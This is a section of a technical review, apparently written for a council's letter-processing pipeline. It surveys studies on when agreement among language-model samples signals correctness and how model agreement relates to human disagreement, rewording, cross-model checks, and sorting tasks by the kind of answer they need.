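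In the same run, agreement between answers was a more reliable sign of correctness on one benchmark than on another. The first two answers matched on 412 of 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, and 97% of those answers were right. On the harder OlympiadBench, they matched on 475 of 675 problems, and only 73% were right. The first two answers had matched on 128 of the 249 OlympiadBench problems that the pipeline got wrong. The council would need to calibrate agreement separately for each subtask, and it would still miss some errors because wrong answers can also match.

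### Wrong answers that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), by Hexiang Tan and colleagues, separates errors that every sample repeats from errors that vary. Tan's team drew fifteen samples per question, according to Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and the repeated ones with 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. If all fifteen samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so a correct answer with one stray sample looks riskier than the wrong one.

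Consistent wrong answers can be very common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 for each case. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's agreement was above 80% on 77% of entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of the agreement came from the order of the multiple-choice options. Shuffling them reduced the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the figures are rough because, as Althoubi points out, members of a graduate course made the runs separately and didn't log exact model versions.

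Current models make fewer mistakes on easy questions but still repeat some of those mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each of 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. They ran all 544 prompts six times on each of 18 models. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their chance of being right on all sixteen tries at a task, four at each version, averaged 85.8%.

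If a model with 97% accuracy made mistakes at random, it would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest from prompts that it failed only sometimes. Resampling exposes the occasional failures, but it exposes the constant ones only if the wrong answers differ from each other, and Kelly and colleagues' scores do not show whether they did.

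GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest-scoring model, also made the most consistent mistakes. Kelly and colleagues' averages imply that when at least one of its four tries at a prompt was wrong, all four were wrong more than 80% of the time. For the next four models, the figure was between about 38% and 48%. A more accurate model may therefore make fewer errors, but a router may have more trouble detecting them because the answers vary less.

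Althoubi found both effects when turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it writes out its working before answering. The Qwen3 models use the same weights with this mode on or off, so nothing else about the model changes. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, including from 30% to 49% for the larger model on MATH-500. But it also reduced the share of problems on which most answers were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit from voting changed little.

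*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models on known medical mistakes and found that the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to them, so choosing a more consistent model doesn't prevent these mistakes. Within any one model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict vulnerability. A router needs that relationship because it compares items answered by the same model.

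### Rewording the question

In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared how much scores vary when a question is reworded and when the same wording is resampled. They took 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, wrote five versions of each question with the same meaning, and drew five answers to each version from each of six models. On science and mathematics questions, resampling caused most of the variation. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, rewording caused slightly more (a variance of 0.043 against 0.035). The council's pipeline reads letters, which is closer to DROP's task, so the council should test different wordings as well as repeated samples.

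Kelly and colleagues' results also suggest that small changes to a task affect whether a model gets it right. When one of the top twelve models failed at least one try at a task, it usually failed on only one of the four versions and got the other three right every time (61% to 85% of such tasks, depending on the model). A pipeline can't copy this test directly, because some of the versions have different correct answers. It needs rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged, and it has to pay for an answer to each.

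Some errors persist however the question is reworded. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls these persistent errors and describes two closely related Llama models that make the same mistake on a medical question. One of them gives the same wrong answer every time, so measuring its uncertainty can't reveal the mistake. Checking the answer against an outside source might reveal it, as with the council's rule check on postcodes.

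### Probes and trained checkers

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tried to catch repeated errors by adding a probe. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short trivia and medical questions. On the trivia questions, semantic entropy detected errors better than the probe for the Llama and Ministral models. The probe did better for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma. Many of Qwen's right and wrong answers had zero entropy, but the probe often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

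The researchers then combined the two signals in a simple formula fitted to marked answers, which usually reduced the selective risk at a given coverage. The improvement mattered most when they set a strict limit on errors. For Ministral on biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought the error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question, because too many wrong answers had low entropy. Adding the probe lowered this minimum error rate. On the hardest benchmark, the combination did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets.

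A trained checker can also replace the model's own stated confidence. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used 8,000 marked examples to train an add-on that judges the Qwen3-14B model's answers. Compared with calibrated P(True) on trivia questions, the checker raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also beat P(True) without retraining on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, but with the penalty for errors included, it scored worse than declining every question.

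Althoubi found a similar failure to transfer. A formula combining six signals, fitted on MATH-500, gained nothing over plain agreement on four other benchmarks (an average AUROC change of −0.0003). One of the signals, a high probability for the answer token, indicated a right answer in the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. Weighting votes by confidence did not significantly beat a simple majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. A council that wants a trained checker would therefore have to mark a sample of its own letters, and test the checker again whenever it changes the model or its settings.

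### A second model from another developer

If two models learned different things, one might recognise the other's repeated mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this without asking the second model to write anything. In their example, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model then processes the question and answer and gives "1942" a low probability. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, they compute the cross-model perplexity:

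$$\mathrm{CMP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t)\right)$$

Here $p_v(y_t)$ is the probability that the second model assigns to a token given the question and the earlier tokens. The result is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token has a probability of 0.01. At 100, the pipeline should treat the answer as possibly wrong.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a second model's surprise at the first model's answer had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The best pairing used two 7-billion-parameter models from different developers. The answering model's entropy was no better than guessing (0.50), while the other model's surprise scored 0.90. The benefit on MMLU did not depend on how much stronger the second model was, which suggests that a different background matters more than extra ability. The method can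 also do worse than the answering model's own uncertainty. When Qwen checked a Llama model's trivia answers, it scored 0.77, while Llama's own perplexity scored 0.89. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit for current commercial models is uncertain.

Disagreement with a stronger model does not guarantee that the stronger model is right. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, therefore subtract the stronger model's disagreement with itself:

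$$S=P(\text{strong}\neq\text{weak answer})-P(\text{strong}\neq\text{strong}').$$

The last term is the chance that two separate answers from the stronger model differ. Suppose the stronger model spreads its answers evenly over ten options, one of which is the weak model's answer. It disagrees with the weak model 90% of the time, but it also disagrees with itself 90% of the time, so the score is zero and the stronger model isn't worth paying for. If the stronger model always gives the same answer, and that answer differs from the weak model's, the score is 1. On three benchmarks, when at most 40% of questions could go to the stronger model, choosing them by this score worked better than choosing them with perfect knowledge of the weak model's errors would have. Some of those errors were on questions that the stronger model couldn't answer either.

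Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can't expose a mistake that both make, and models from different developers share many mistakes. Ding found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than expected by chance, given each model's error rate. In one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial tasks, 15 of the 18 models, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed the same version of the question. Models failed 78 of 108 tries at that version, but only 11 tries at the other three versions combined.

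Checking one model's answers against another's is much less useful when the models share errors. Suppose two models each get 10% of the council's topic labels wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of labels. If the second model is also wrong on half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 5%. The check would miss any error where both give the same wrong label. A second developer's model is worth trying on factual subtasks, where it can catch errors that resampling misses, but the council should measure how often the two models' errors overlap on marked letters before treating agreement as confirmation.

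### Questions without an answer key

Almost all of these experiments use questions with one accepted answer, and benchmark designers deliberately remove questions without one. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 tasks, then dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people solved the original version, and another 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or an inaccurate answer key. This filtering makes the scores fairer, but it also removes questions like whether the care-home letter's objection is "reasonable".

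An AUROC of 0.87 therefore measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, but not how it behaves when officers would disagree. If a model calls the care-home objection unreasonable in all ten samples, that counts as a success when the answer key is "unreasonable" and as a repeated error when it is "reasonable". Either way, the score doesn't reflect the split among officers. Only items labelled separately by several people can show whether a model's answers vary more where people disagree.

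Noorani and colleagues' score, like the cost rule, could keep letters that officers disagree about from reaching them. Suppose officers replaced the stronger model and split 60/40 on a letter. If the model gives the majority verdict, a random officer disagrees with it 40% of the time, while two random officers disagree with each other 48% of the time. The score is the first rate minus the second, or −0.08, so the letter stays on the direct path.

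## Studies comparing where models agree with where people disagree

When several people and several models have each labelled the same items, every item falls into one of four cases.

If the models agree among themselves and people do too, the router uses the model's answer, which is fine as long as both groups chose the same one. If both groups are divided, the item correctly takes the option path. If only the models disagree, an officer spends a minute on an easy question. The serious error occurs when only people disagree, because the router then sends the item down the direct path.

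### Eight image classifiers and up to 51 people

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, counted all four cases for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They trained eight classifiers from three families and ran them on two collections of small pictures. In CIFAR-10H, about 51 people had sorted each of 10,000 photographs into one of ten classes of animals and vehicles. In FER+, up to ten people had chosen one of eight emotions for each of 3,572 faces. Singh and Pakrashi treated a group as disagreeing if even one member chose a different label.

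| Models | People | What the router does | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Direct path | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Disagree | Agree | Option path, unnecessarily | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Agree | Disagree | Direct path, by mistake | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Disagree | Disagree | Option path | 13.9% | 38.5% |

People disagreed on 64% of the pictures in CIFAR-10H and 72% of those in FER+. When the models disagreed about a picture, these rates rose to 85% and 88%. When the models agreed, the rates fell only to about 60% in both collections, so agreement among the models was weak evidence that people would agree.

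The researchers also tested whether graded measures of uncertainty tracked human disagreement better than a simple count of the models' votes. They ranked the pictures by each model's uncertainty and by how much people disagreed, then compared the rankings. The correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, ran from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the uncertainty of all eight models gave 0.36 and 0.57, slightly better than the best single model. Disagreement among the models' votes gave 0.32 and 0.42.

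People still disagreed about some pictures that passed a strict confidence threshold. The models' average confidence was above 0.95 on 84.0% of the CIFAR-10H pictures and 49.1% of the FER+ faces, and the models almost never disagreed on these. Singh and Pakrashi measured human disagreement as entropy, scaled from 0 (everyone agreed) to 1 (an even split across all the classes). It averaged 0.057 on CIFAR-10H and 0.156 on FER+ above the threshold, compared with 0.075 and 0.247 for all pictures. A score of 0.057 corresponds to between one and two dissenters among 51 people, and 0.156 to one among ten.

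### How much of the disagreement is real

One dissenter among 51 people may just have clicked the wrong button. If each person slipped on 2% of pictures, at least one of 51 people would slip on 64% of them ($1-0.98^{51}$), which is the share of CIFAR-10H pictures on which people disagreed. At the same rate, a panel of eight would disagree on 15%, and the eight models disagreed on 16.5%. Much of the difference between people and models could therefore come from the difference in panel size.

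The models' accuracy also suggests that few of these pictures were contested. Of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H pictures on which only people disagreed, most of the models chose the wrong label on only 8. Careless mistakes probably don't explain all the disagreement, because people's second choices were similar to their first, such as cat with dog and deer with horse. But the photographs are only 32 pixels square, and sharper ones would settle most disagreements about whether an animal is a deer. Like the council officer with the smudged postcode, these people are missing a fact.

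The FER+ result is harder to dismiss as labeling mistakes. If ten people each mislabeled 2% of faces at random, they would disagree on 18% of faces, but the real panels disagreed on 72%. Most of the models gave a label other than the accepted one on 103 of the 1,195 faces with human-only disagreement, or 9%. On the other 91% they matched the label that most people chose, but this doesn't show that the minority was wrong. One person may see sadness where another sees a neutral face, and a sharper photograph might not change either person's mind. The 33.5% figure includes faces with a single dissenter, so it is an upper limit on how many were seriously contested.

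These classifiers also differ from the council's model. They learned from one label per picture, and nobody gave them written instructions to interpret.

### Political texts and written codebooks

Nakamura and colleagues compared language models with three human coders and found a closer link with human disagreement. They drew 100 texts from each of their 14 political-science studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it concerned fiscal policy. The coders worked separately and didn't discuss hard cases. Pairs of coders agreed on 98.7% of texts when looking for negative campaigning, but on only 53.3% when looking for emotive rhetoric.

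For each text, the researchers took the share of models that answered yes, $p$, and computed

$$G = 2p(1-p),$$

which is the chance that two randomly drawn models give different answers. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, $G$ averaged 0.075 on texts where the three coders agreed and 0.250 where they split. In the other seven it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. For most models, small changes to the prompt also changed the answer more often on texts that divided the coders. Repeated runs of one model gave some warning too, though how much depended on the model.

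The researchers then recruited five subject specialists for two of the studies. From each study, they chose the ten texts with the most model agreement and the ten with the least. Pairs of specialists gave the same answer 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts and 60% of the time on the low-agreement texts. Two people would disagree 7% of the time if each slipped on 3.5% of the texts, so there is little sign that the specialists disagreed where the models agreed for any reason beyond occasional slips. But the high-agreement texts were the clearest tenth, and a direct path in real use would also handle many less clear ones.

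A router could also miss many of the texts that split the coders, because the averages don't show how the models' disagreement was distributed. An average $G$ of 0.25 could mean that the models were moderately divided on every such text, or that they split evenly on half and agreed completely on the other half, which the router would miss. The 13 models ranged from a small 2024 model to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A council of only two or three similar models would probably show less variation.

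Other studies of text labelling give mixed results. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) measured how strongly a model's probabilities favoured one label on BABE, a set of news sentences that people had marked for bias. People agreed more on the sentences where the Luna and Sonnet 5 models were more certain, but this pattern was weaker and uneven for Qwen3-32B. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of samples. The paper cites earlier findings that people disagree with each other more often than models do on such tasks.

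*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch between human and model agreement. Two human annotators labelled 90 items from abstracts, with labels such as "answered" and "not addressed", and reached a kappa of 0.17. Pairs of models reached 0.20 to 0.71, and two leading models from different companies gave identical labels on 67 items. A router that relied on agreement between those two models would have treated the 67 items as safe to automate. However, one annotator was a non-expert whose kappa with every other rater, human or model, was at most 0.17. With only two annotators, it is hard to tell whether the low human agreement reflects a contested task or one unreliable annotator.

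### Which sentences matter

Some subtasks require a model to choose what is important, as when the council wants the main points of a long letter. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models with people who had highlighted web pages for their own purposes, using 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 documents. Each model ranked the sentences of a document by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

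Two people who both highlight opening paragraphs will overlap even if they care about different things. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap expected between sentences of similar position and length:

$$\text{excess}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|-\mathbb{E}|A'\cap B'|}{b}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of sentences, $A'$ and $B'$ are random substitutes with similar positions and lengths, and $b$ is the number of sentences in each set. In the median document, each reader or model chose 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers shared 4.1 of their choices, 0.6 more than expected, which gives an excess of 0.04. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, shared 8.7 sentences, 2.8 more than expected, which gives an excess of 0.20.

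Those two models were unusually similar. Median agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, still more than twice the agreement among readers. Pairs of the smallest models agreed about as much as readers did (0.041). No model agreed with readers clearly more than readers agreed with each other.

The comparison favours the models in two ways. The researchers used each model's top choices but sampled at random from readers who had highlighted too much. When they also sampled the two leading models' choices at random, the gap between those models and the readers fell by half, from 0.163 to 0.082. The models also shared an instruction, while readers highlighted for their own reasons. One of the researchers runs the highlighting platform, which is less of a concern because the paper reports its failed predictions and corrected errors at length.

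Readers with different purposes answer different questions, so their low agreement doesn't prove that any one question is contested. Their disagreement does matter for the option path, where the council wants drafts that reflect different priorities. Drafts from three companies' models may all pick out the same sentences, and asking one model to play different roles may add even less variety. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), one model playing different experts agreed with itself at a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90, while different models playing the same expert agreed at about 0.48 to 0.64.

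### Similar answers to open-ended questions

A model's samples can agree even when a request has many good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar each pair was, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same sentence word for word.

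Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that two answers can have a similarity score above 0.8 without sharing an idea. They examined pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 20% or 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs did. So the models do repeat ideas, but part of the similarity comes from answering the same request in the same style.

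Neither team knows whether people would give less repetitive answers than models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from newer models compared it to a river, but that is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but dropped the results because they suspected that models had written most of them.

They also tested whether rewording the prompt produces more variety, which would help a council that needs distinct drafts. In one version they told the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, and in another they told it to avoid what most models would write. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to 34–35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. Much of the added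 variety may therefore have been in the wording, so the council would need to compare the arguments in its drafts before showing them to an officer.

Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers. Models' ratings matched the average human rating less closely on the answers that divided people most. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model judging conversations that five people had labelled. The model's yes-or-no judgments matched the human label 93% of the time when all five people agreed and 80% when only a majority did. Some drop is unavoidable, since a different group of people would be more likely to change a label that barely won the vote. These results show that models match people less well on contested items, but a router could identify those items only if the models' own answers also varied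 on them.

### Agreement on the parts of a judgment

People who disagree about a verdict may agree on most of the judgments behind it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose the better of two responses to a request, across 50,013 such pairs. Each model also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

Across the full collection, two models chose the same winner 74.0% of the time and agreed on attributes 88.2% of the time. The researchers then selected 11,524 pairs of responses on which at least a third of the models had preferred the less popular response. On these pairs, agreement on the winner fell to 49.8%, no better than chance, but this follows from how they chose the pairs. Agreement on attributes is more informative because it fell by only four points, to 84.3%. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 selected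 cases, agreeing 57.6% of the time on the winner and 92.8% on attributes.

In one example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. They seem to have disagreed about which quality mattered more. Cao and colleagues describe each model's choice with a weighted sum:

$$P(\text{prefers A})\approx\sigma(b+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

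The list $\mathbf{d}$ records which response has more of each attribute, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The fitted weights were stable within each model but differed between models, with an average correlation of 0.61.

The care-home letter could work the same way. Most officers would agree that it describes a real hardship and ignores the accidents. Suppose the hardship counts +1 towards "reasonable", the missing accidents count −1, and $b$ is 0. An officer who gives the hardship a weight of 2 and the missing accidents a weight of 1 gets a total of 1, which means a 73% probability of calling the letter reasonable. Reversing the weights lowers the probability to 27%.

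This suggests a test for human-only disagreement that could be used even when all twenty samples give the same verdict. The pipeline could ask the model about the parts of "reasonable" separately and use the option path when important parts point in opposite directions. Cao and colleagues didn't test this routing, but they showed that learning new weights from reference labels raised agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new items. If the council set its own weights, it would openly decide what "reasonable" means for every letter.

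Splitting a judgment into parts works less well when the parts are factual. Models that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct.

### Why the findings differ

The size of the human panel explains some of the difference between the image and political-text studies. If 2% of people would dissent on an item, a panel of three splits 6% of the time and a panel of 51 splits 64% of the time. If 20% would dissent, the panel of three splits 48% of the time and the panel of 51 almost always splits. A split among Nakamura and colleagues' three coders is therefore much better evidence of serious disagreement than a single dissenter in CIFAR-10H. The council should record how many officers dissent and why, because whether any officer dissents depends heavily on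 how many are asked.

Written rules probably matter too. A clearer codebook that Nakamura and colleagues tried on one task raised agreement among the coders from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale like kappa's. Several recent models reached similar agreement with the coders, though two older, smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. When people and models use the same codebook, a gap in it can cause problems for both. People who highlight a web page have no such rules and may rely on purposes that aren't in a model's prompt. The council's question about "reasonable" objections, asked without further guidance, is closer to that case. Still, the link between human and model disagreement was about as strong in the seven studies where coders agreed least, so a router can sometimes detect disagreement even when a rule is vague.

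Shared training data could explain why models from different companies choose the same sentences or metaphors, but the evidence is indirect. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that models from different countries agreed as much as models from the same country. They could not find a model with public training data that was available to run, so they could not check whether models trained on different texts would still agree.

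If seven of ten people call a post offensive, standard training gives the model the label "offensive" and discards the other three opinions. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, found that training on such single labels pushed a model's stated probabilities towards 0 and 1, even for texts that had divided people. They then trained models to explain why people might disagree and rewarded them for stating a confidence close to the human split. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation with people's votes rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on sarcasm, from 0.71 to 0.77 on sentiment and from 0.63 to 0.75 on offensiveness. Accuracy also rose slightly.

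These correlations rise when a model chooses the majority label as well as when it matches the size of the split, so they aren't comparable with Singh and Pakrashi's. The benefit of training also barely carried over to new tasks. On sarcasm, the untrained model scored 0.34, and models that Lu and colleagues trained on the other two tasks scored 0.35 and 0.36. A council would need a model it could retrain and a set of letters that several officers had judged.

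A cheaper approach is to ask the model how people would answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of predicting how people would disagree about hate speech, emotions and chatbot preferences. In one, the model gave the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers counted how often each label came up. In the other, the model directly estimated the share of people who would choose a label. The direct estimate tracked human disagreement better in 95% of 120 paired comparisons.

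Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions that had been trained to reason using problems with checkable answers. On the most divisive items, the reasoning versions came closer than the ordinary ones to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Writing out the reasoning step by step helped the ordinary models, so the training, rather than the step-by-step reasoning, may explain the poorer match. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may behave differently.

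The council could ask the model directly, with a question such as "Out of ten officers, how many would call this objection reasonable?" This takes one call instead of twenty, and the model can answer "six" for a letter even when its own verdict on that letter never changes. The council should compare these estimates with how officers split in double-blind checks before using them to route letters.

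## Studies of sorting tasks in advance by the kind of answer they need

The council could avoid sampling every letter several times by first classifying each subtask by whether it needs one answer or several. This could also catch a contested question that the model answers the same way every time, but only if the person or model classifying it can tell from the wording that people would disagree.

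### Eight kinds of task

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sorted prompts into eight categories to work out when repetitive answers are a fault. Repetition is a fault when a chatbot is asked for jokes, for example, but not when it is asked to do a sum. For each category, they defined what makes two answers meaningfully different.

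| Category | Example | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several right answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method, same answer |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution or strategy |
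| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

Someone can check answers in the first four categories against a fact or a calculation. The next two allow partial checks, and the last two allow none. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) divides tasks more coarsely, separating factual questions, code and mathematics from open-ended tasks such as continuing a story.

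Jain and colleagues tested their definitions on 22 people, who each marked 105 pairs of answers as "same" or "different". Half saw the definition for the relevant category, and half got only a general instruction to look for meaningful differences. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the definitions are close to what people already mean by a real difference. Language models that used the definitions agreed closely with the people who had not seen them (correlations of 0.90 to 0.94). A standard measure of similarity in meaning reached only 0.78, and a comparison of vocabulary reached 0.63. People agreed with each other on 99% of judgments about questions with one right answer but only 74% of those about creative writing, though each category had just 15 pairs.

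### Adding variety only where it is useful

The researchers then used the categories to control how much a model's answers vary. The model assigns the prompt to a category, then receives an instruction written for that category. It is instructed to change elements such as tone and genre for a riddle, to use another method for a mathematics problem, and to keep the answer the same for a question with one right answer.

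In one study, researchers drew five answers to each of 344 prompts. On questions with one right answer, general requests for "different" responses produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With an instruction written for this category of question, three commercial models kept to a single answer. On open-ended prompts, all five models gave more varied answers with category-specific instructions than with general ones.

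The method depends on first putting each prompt in the right category. Claude Sonnet 4 did this for 86% of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 84%, GPT-4o for 82%, and two small open models for 56% and 46%. Real work may be harder to sort, because 150 of the prompts came from three collections, such as competition mathematics, that each belonged to a single category. People also found most of the remaining prompts easy to classify. Two of the researchers sorted 200 of them separately and disagreed on 11.

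A sorting error could be especially harmful for the council's question about "reasonable" objections. If the model classifies the question as "one right answer", it is next told that the prompt has a single correct answer, which should stay the same. That would make the model even less likely to reveal the dispute than if the council had sampled it several times without sorting the question first.

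The categories also don't show whether it matters who chooses the answer. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, any of which will do, while "Is this objection reasonable?" has only two possible answers but needs someone entitled to choose between them. To route a task, the council therefore has to ask whether competent people would answer it differently and, if so, whether it matters who chooses.

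### Tasks that need both

One prompt can call for consistency in one respect and variety in another. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) places outputs on a scale from homogeneous to heterogeneous and argues that the best position depends on the aim. Consistent answers suit factual accuracy and safety, while varied answers suit brainstorming and fair representation of different social groups. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs consistent facts about drug interactions and warnings about dangerous doses, but also a range of treatments to consider. The framework is conceptual and does not settle which aim should take priority when two conflict.

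The council's replies have the same mixture. Every draft should give the same closure date, but the wording can vary. The council should decide whether to apologise for the lack of consultation. Verdicts on objections need variety at first and consistency later. Officers should see several possible meanings of "reasonable" before the council adopts one. After that, two neighbours who make the same objection should get the same verdict.

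In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals agree on some aspects of a piece of work and disagree on others. They recruited 28 people from a network of freelance creatives to judge advertisements, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. Four models responded to each prompt. The professionals chose between pairs of outputs, rated each output and explained their choices, which produced about 15,000 judgments.

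Raters consistently agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on whether it looked good. They gave similar verdicts on outputs with illegible text or broken layouts, but their rankings of outputs without such faults depended more on taste. Hopkins and colleagues caution that the ratings did not divide cleanly into objective and subjective.

Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (1 when everyone ranks the outputs identically), also changed as the work progressed. For advertisements, it rose from 0.345 at the ideas stage to 0.549 at the final corrections, as comments turned to typography and contrast. For web pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.333, because by then all four models were producing usable pages and people chose by taste. So people may agree about a task only because most of the outputs are bad, and begin to disagree as models improve.

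These figures come from about five people for each kind of work, and W is not corrected for chance. Five people ranking at random would produce an average W of 0.2, so even 0.549 is only moderate agreement.

### Whether models notice ambiguity

A model that sorts prompts has to detect questions with more than one meaning. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, whether questions were ambiguous, such as "When did the team win the championship?" with no team named. On text questions, the models' answers had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, little or no better than guessing. Semantic entropy did about as badly (0.49 to 0.56). It can miss this kind of ambiguity because a model that assumes one team will give the same year every time.

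Chen and colleagues got somewhat better results by making small mechanical edits, such as swapping in a dictionary synonym or changing "who's" to "who is", and checking whether the answers changed. The version that needs no access to the model's internals scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on text and up to 0.79 on questions about pictures. Having a model paraphrase the question worked less well (0.64 against 0.71 in one test on pictures). A model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and its new version may keep only one of the meanings. The council should therefore have people write the rewordings it uses to test a prompt.

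Changing the prompt may not help much. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tried eight prompts for identifying ambiguous sentences, and none was best for every model. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looked inside the models instead, which a council that rents a commercial model can't do.

How much a model's answers change when a question is reworded is not a reliable sign of the question's type either. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four model families on factual questions and on questions about opinions and values. The stability of the answers depended on the type of question, but also on the model and on what the researchers changed in the prompt.

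Most of the questions in Chen and colleagues' tests lack a detail, such as the name of the team. The word "reasonable" poses a harder problem because its meaning depends on a standard. Ni and colleagues came closer to this problem when they gave models the annotators' guidelines and asked them to predict how much people would disagree about each text. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.46 for hate speech, but only 0.23 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers and 0.18 for ambiguous emotions. A small model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55 for hate speech but only 0.02 for helpfulness.

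The researchers also read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. A model that assumes this is unreliable for predicting whether officers would agree on what is "reasonable".

### Prompts that look more precise than they are

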